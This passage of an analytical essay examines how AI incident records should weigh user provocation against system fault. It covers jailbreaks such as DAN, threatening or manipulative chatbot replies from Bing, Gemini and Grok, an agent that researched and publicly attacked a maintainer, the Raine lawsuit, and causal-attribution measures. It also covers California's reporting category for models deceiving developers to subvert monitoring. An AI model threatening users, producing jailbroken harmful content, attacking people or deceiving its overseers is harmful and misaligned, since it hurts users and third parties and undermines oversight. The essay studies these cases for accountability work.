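These points show that the request was necessary for the harmful reply, but the system's weakness may have been necessary too. The same requests produced far fewer harmful replies once Lu and colleagues had capped two models' activations. Manufactured incidents are a real concern, but the AI Incident Database already excludes most of them by screening for harm. Shifting attribution to the user also gives readers little to act on, since engineers can repair a safeguard but can't control what users ask. And it doesn't fit a conversation in which the user has stopped making such requests, as Kevin Roose had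 when he tried to change the subject to films with Bing's chatbot.

Some people argue that provocation should not reduce attribution to the system at all, because a chatbot with millions of users will be exposed to most common provocations within weeks, as happened with ChatGPT and the DAN jailbreak prompt. Similarly, a maker of medicine bottles assumes that toddlers will try to open them, and an investigator who recorded "toddler" as the cause of a poisoning would overlook that the cap was meant to keep toddlers out.

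Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, describe a "detection asymmetry" in which developers see nearly all the early signs of most kinds of incident but have the least incentive to report them. If provocation reduced attribution to the system, developers would have a reason to look for it in every log. They would find it most easily in the logs of distressed people, whose long, emotional messages can look like provocation.

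"Providers must withstand foreseeable provocation" describes a duty. It may be right about who should pay for the harm, but it is a poor rule for recording causes. It would give DAN's endorsement of violence and Gemini's message to a student the same entry, although the first calls for better refusals and the second for a search for rare failures. The rule also needs a limit, because no provider can withstand every provocation, and a team of specialists who spend weeks looking for a jailbreak will probably find one. Coders would have to grade the provocation to apply that limit.

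A database can avoid both problems by recording the degree of elicitation in one field and whether a safeguard failed in another, so that neither entry lowers the other. Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of incident taxonomies gives some support for this arrangement. They argue that conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine people's obligations, but that a database can usefully apply several taxonomies at once because each is used to answer different questions.

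Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, give another reason to record causes separately from fault. They reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability. The two goals often require opposite designs. For example, a company that expects a fine is less likely to volunteer a report. A cause field that also assigned blame to the user or the company would face the same conflict on a smaller scale.

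The extra field has drawbacks. Volunteers usually have to fill it in from a partial transcript, and two coders who agree on everything else may disagree on "steered" and "triggered". A company could also quote "steered" to a jury as if it meant the user was at fault. But it could already quote a clause in the description that way, and a dispute over what a user typed is easier to settle than one over who deserves the blame. Separate fields therefore seem the best of the three approaches, provided that the entry also records who elicited the persona and how sure the coder is.

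### Elicited behaviour in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of incident. Three require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage).

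The remaining kind requires no harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only kind with an exclusion for elicitation, which requires the deception to happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The exclusion has limits. If engineers test a model's coding and catch it deceiving them, the event could still be reportable because the test wasn't designed to elicit deception. A member of the public who coaxes a chatbot into such behaviour probably isn't running an evaluation in the law's sense. If somebody dies or is injured, the other three kinds of incident apply whether or not anyone elicited the behaviour.

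The principle behind this is sensible, even if the legislators didn't state it this way. When nobody has been hurt, a report is useful mainly as evidence of what the model might do by itself, and deliberate elicitation weakens that evidence. Once somebody has been hurt, the harm needs explaining however it came about. A coder can apply the same principle to chatbot personas, though hardly any persona case would meet the law's thresholds.

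New York came closer to a rule about users with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Its list of "safety incidents" included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Behavior that a user had requested did not qualify under this wording, but the wording covered only one of the four kinds of event listed. The event also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or a billion dollars of damage. Gemini's message would have met the condition about requests but not the one about risk.

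The phrase "at the request of a user" would have been hard to apply to steered behaviour. Roose pressed Bing for closeness and Bing told him it loved him, and lawyers could have argued for a long time about whether he had requested that.

The same text had a more useful test for harm inflicted by a person who came between the developer and the victim. Such harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols. A user's breaking the rules would not automatically have excused the developer. The test combines a question about causes with two about what the developer should have done. This suits a statute but would make the cause field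 in an incident record less clear.

Neither provision survived in that form. An amending bill, published on the New York State Senate's site, repealed the earlier article and adopted California's definition, including the exclusion for evaluations. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act still lets a large developer argue that another person is responsible for the harm, so whoever hears the case will have to decide the question of user involvement.

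### Foreseeable misuse in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 would call much of what DAN's users did "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term means using a system in a way that doesn't fit its intended purpose but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must estimate the risks of such misuse in advance and take measures against them. They can't satisfy this duty by forbidding the misuse in their terms, because the duty covers uses outside the intended purpose.

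The duty is a limited guide for incident records because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. It also concerns what a provider should do beforehand, so a breach would help establish fault but wouldn't show what caused a particular reply.

The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is more relevant to people who code incident records. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, it covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, among other outcomes. It makes no exception for cases where the user provoked the system. But Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no measurable threshold for serious harm to health, so it would be hard to say whether Gemini's message, which frightened a student for a day, qualifies.

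### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI's defence is the best-known example of a provider citing a user's conduct.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about risk factors that predated his use of it by several years. The company also argued that his harm was "caused or contributed to, directly and proximately, in whole or in part" by his misuse, including unforeseeable use, as PC Gamer quoted from The Guardian.

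According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI said the teenager had broken its terms and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past its warnings. His family accuse OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was faulting the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

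The filing combines claims that a coder should separate. Earlier risk factors may have contributed to the death, but they don't rule out that the chatbot did too, because a bad reply may affect a vulnerable person most. The referrals to help are evidence that a safeguard worked some of the time. If the figure is right, they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger, which makes it harder to call the use unforeseeable.

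A breach of terms is even weaker evidence of what caused an incident. PC Gamer reports that the policies OpenAI cited prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Under that rule, a suicidal person may count as misusing the chatbot just by telling it what is wrong. The rule may have legal effect, but breaking it by asking for help isn't provocation.

The words "in whole or in part" allow for comparative fault, under which a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the damages by the injured person's share. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to defective products in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The percentages add up to 100 because the court is dividing one sum of money. They also measure conduct, so a person can be a cause of an event without being at fault. California judges a child's conduct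 by what a reasonably careful child of the same age would do.

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's misuse defence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a November 2025 motion to handle the case jointly with others. The court held a hearing on 30 January 2026. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) dates the order coordinating the twelve cases to February and lists basic questions still open, such as whether a chatbot is a product or a service. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that another family's claim has since joined the proceedings.

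In another suit against OpenAI, reported in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously. As CNA describes it, the law doesn't address whether a company can instead blame what the user did.

Plaintiffs, too, have reasons to choose wording that favours their case. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), a report on suits filed in October, describes a 15-year-old who also died by suicide and says that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations about death. Without the full log, a coder should treat this allegation as cautiously as a company's claim of misuse.

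### A framework that leaves intent out

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor applies eight criteria to an incident and classifies it as "escalate", "alert" or "discard". For the first criterion, the assessor judges whether AI was a causal factor and states how confident they are. The criterion doesn't require an estimate of the AI's share of the cause, so an incident involving a provoked system can meet it as easily as one involving an unprovoked system.

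They considered and rejected a criterion for the intent of the people involved. In their view, an assessor doesn't need to know their intent to decide on escalation and can rarely determine it in the first hours. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report certain outbreaks whether natural or deliberate.

The comparison works for an emergency, when containing a disease matters more than finding out who released it. It doesn't show that a permanent record should omit intent, because people trying to prevent a repeat need to know whether the disease leaked from a laboratory or somebody released it deliberately. The people who maintain an incident database have months to find out and can correct its entries.

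User involvement does matter in the framework when it makes the AI's role uncertain. Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents, one of them an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They discarded the ricin case because AI involvement was unconfirmed and the accused already knew some toxicology. The harm might have happened without the chatbot, which is a better reason to lower attribution than bad behaviour by the user.

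For psychological harm from chatbots, they found that the but-for test can't be answered for a single interaction, because one reply among thousands seldom makes an identifiable difference to somebody's state of mind. They therefore grouped interactions with a shared root cause and assessed the group, which then qualified for escalation. Their results depend on the assessors' judgement and on only ten incidents, but assessing many conversations together also makes a numerical measure possible.

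### Calculating each factor's contribution

The excess fraction is the share of an event's probability that disappears when one factor is replaced by a neutral alternative. If p is the rate of the behaviour as it happened, and q is the rate after the replacement, then

excess fraction = (p − q) / p

Suppose a chatbot threatened a user who had pressed it for an hour, and an investigator reran the conversation under three conditions.

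| Model | User's messages | Rate of threats |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the incident | As sent | 0.40 |
| The one in the incident | Neutral | 0.001 |
| A comparison model | As sent | 0.02 |

The user's fraction is (0.40 − 0.001) / 0.40, or 99.75%. The system's is (0.40 − 0.02) / 0.40, or 95%.

The fractions add up to 194.75% because most of the threats needed both the provocation and this particular model, and each fraction counts those threats in full. If the comparison model never threatens people who send neutral messages, the rate of 0.40 consists of 0.001 that this model would produce without provocation, 0.02 that the provoking messages would also draw from the comparison model, and 0.379 that requires both this model and the provocation. That last part is 94.75% of the total, which is the amount by which the fractions exceed 100%.

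A court, or anyone else who needs shares that add up to 100%, can split the joint part equally. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does this when there are two factors, and it assigns about 52% to the user and about 48% to the system. But the equal split is a convention, and the reruns provide no evidence that it is better than splitting the joint part 70 to 30.

The system's 95% also doesn't depend on the user's 99.75%. The investigator calculated it with the user's messages held fixed, so proving that the user pressed hard doesn't lower it. Provocation lowers the system's fraction only when it is strong enough to make the comparison model produce threats too. If the comparison model had produced threats at a rate of 0.35, the system's fraction would have been (0.40 − 0.35) / 0.40, or 12.5%.

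Provocation should therefore reduce attribution to a particular system roughly in proportion to how often comparable systems would have given way to it. A system can still have a fault when the fraction is low. If no car on the market had seat belts, swapping one car for another would save few lives, but the missing belts would still be a fault. In the second version of the example, a coder should write that this model did little worse than its rival and that both gave way, since a fault common to all models is worth recording even though it doesn't show up in the calculation.

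In Lu and colleagues' results, adding a character made harmful replies at least 14 times as common in every model, so the character's excess fraction was at least about 93%. Capping two of the models cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, so the system's fraction was nearly 60% relative to the capped version. The two fractions add up to more than 100%. Comparing the system with an uncapped rival model might have given it a much smaller fraction, so anyone who reports a fraction has to name the comparison.

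### What the fractions assume

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) sets out when such a fraction can be used to answer the but-for question. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that an event would not have happened without a factor, given that both occurred. The excess fraction equals this probability if the groups being compared do not differ in anything else that affects the outcome, and if the factor never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened.

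Controlled reruns can satisfy the first condition. The second is doubtful for a comparison of models, because the rival might threaten the user in some runs in which the original would have stayed polite. Without the second condition, Tian and Pearl's formulas give only a range:

lowest value = (p − q) / p, or zero if that is negative
highest value = the smaller of p and 1 − q, divided by p

The probability that the system was necessary lies between 95% and 100% with the rival at 0.02, and between 12.5% and 100% with the rival at 0.35. The second range is too wide to be very informative. A large excess fraction is therefore fairly safe evidence that the system was necessary in a single incident, but a small one doesn't show that the system made no difference.

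The investigator needs to choose the neutral messages as carefully as they do the arithmetic. "Neutral messages" might mean the same questions without the pressing, or questions on a different subject, and the two can give different rates. The calculation also has the same problems as replaying a conversation, so the investigator has to state where the reruns started and what was held fixed.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) offers a measure that needs no rates, so it can be used when nobody can rerun anything. They give a cause a degree of responsibility of 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In a vote of 6 to 5, each voter in the majority has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result by switching. In a vote of 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch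 before one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

In the case of the requested kidnapper, the request and the system's weakness each have a degree of 1, since removing either prevents the threat. If two people had baited Grok in the same thread and either post would have been enough, each post would have a degree of 1/2. Grok's instructions would still have a degree of 1 if Grok would have ignored both posts without those instructions. The measure does not account for how likely a reply was, so it is better for comparing several causes than for judging the effect of one user's persistence.

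Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected given what it knew before acting. Foreseeability is therefore part of blame. By this measure, OpenAI's blame could rise as it learned about DAN, even though the causes of DAN's answers stayed the same.

### The cases side by side

Nobody has published rates for the original incidents, so a coder still has to describe them in words. In the table, "match" compares the behaviour with what the user asked for, and "known" and "potential" apply to the degree of elicitation. The table omits Adam Raine's conversations because the two sides' accounts conflict and no court has resolved the dispute.

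| Case | Elicitation | Match | Persisted after objection | Harm to | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Requested | Close for the character, looser for single answers | No objection known | Nobody identified | Known |
| DPD's critical poem | Requested | Close | No objection known | DPD's reputation | Known |
| Chatbots that impersonated a professor | Requested by the stalker | Close | She was not in the chats | The professor | Known |
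| Chatbots built to promote self-harm | Requested by their makers | Close | Unknown | Groups, no individual described | Potential |
| Celebrity imitations on Character.AI | Requested by their makers; triggered or unprompted for teenagers | Unclear | Unknown | Teenage users | Potential |
| Roose, destructive acts | Steered, close to requested | Close | He raised none | Nobody | Known |
| Roose, love | Steered, then triggered | Partial, then none | Yes, after four of five requests | Roose, who slept badly | Known |
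| Von Hagen, plain question | Triggered | None | No objection known | Doubtful, as he felt no personal risk | Potential |
| Von Hagen, leading questions | Steered | Partial | No clear objection | Doubtful, as above | Known |
| Date dispute with Bing | Triggered | None | Yes, after corrections | Nobody identified | Potential |
| mirobin and the article | Steered | Partial | No objection known | Nobody identified | Potential |
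| Gupta in India | Triggered, then steered | None | Yes, after a threat to report it | Nobody identified | Potential |
| The Washington Post and Bing | Steered, lightly | Partial | No objection known | Nobody identified | Known |
| Lazar and Bing | No code, as his messages are unpublished | Unknown | Unknown | Lazar, according to the database | None |
| Gemini and the student | Unprompted | None | No objection known | Reddy, scared for over a day | Potential |
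| SupremacyAGI | Requested | Close | No objection known | Nobody identified | Known |
| Copilot and the emojis | Steered | Opposite of the request | No later objection known | Nobody identified | Potential |
| Fraser, the Joker | Steered, close to requested | Close | No objection known | Nobody identified | Known |
| Fraser, ending it all | Steered | None | No objection known | Nobody identified | Potential |
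| Grok on surnames | Triggered | None | Yes, after corrections | Jewish people, whom the posts attacked | Potential |
| Grok on Hitler | Steered | Close | No objection known | Jewish people, whom the posts attacked | Known |
| Grok 4's surname | Triggered | None | No objection known | Nobody identified | Potential |
| MJ Rathbun | Steered by its operator | Partial | Apologised, but left the post online | Shambaugh | Potential |

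Two columns of the Rathbun entry are disputable. Gomez and colleagues rated the case "alert" and filed it under loss of control, describing an agent that "autonomously" researched and targeted a maintainer. On that reading, the elicitation would be "triggered" by the closed pull request. Classifying it as "steered" would give more weight to the personality file and the instruction to blog. If reruns with a neutral file produced as many attacks, the personality file's excess fraction would be about zero.

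The word "partial" is also debatable. The operator had told the agent to blog about its interactions on GitHub, and the attack was a blog post about one of them, so a strict coder could enter "close". But the operator's known instructions don't mention researching a critic or accusing him of prejudice, and those actions did the harm.

Grok's remarks about surnames raise a different problem because a troll on X had set out to anger people by mocking dead children. "Steered" is a possible code if elicitation includes what anyone in the thread posts. The table uses "triggered" because the scale covers only what the person talking to the chatbot did, and no known message shows that person pressing for antisemitism. Under the same rule, Marvin von Hagen's tweets about Bing's instructions did not count against other people who asked about him. A coder who keeps "triggered" should add that another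 account had baited the thread, since Grok's designers would need to know that its input included the bait.
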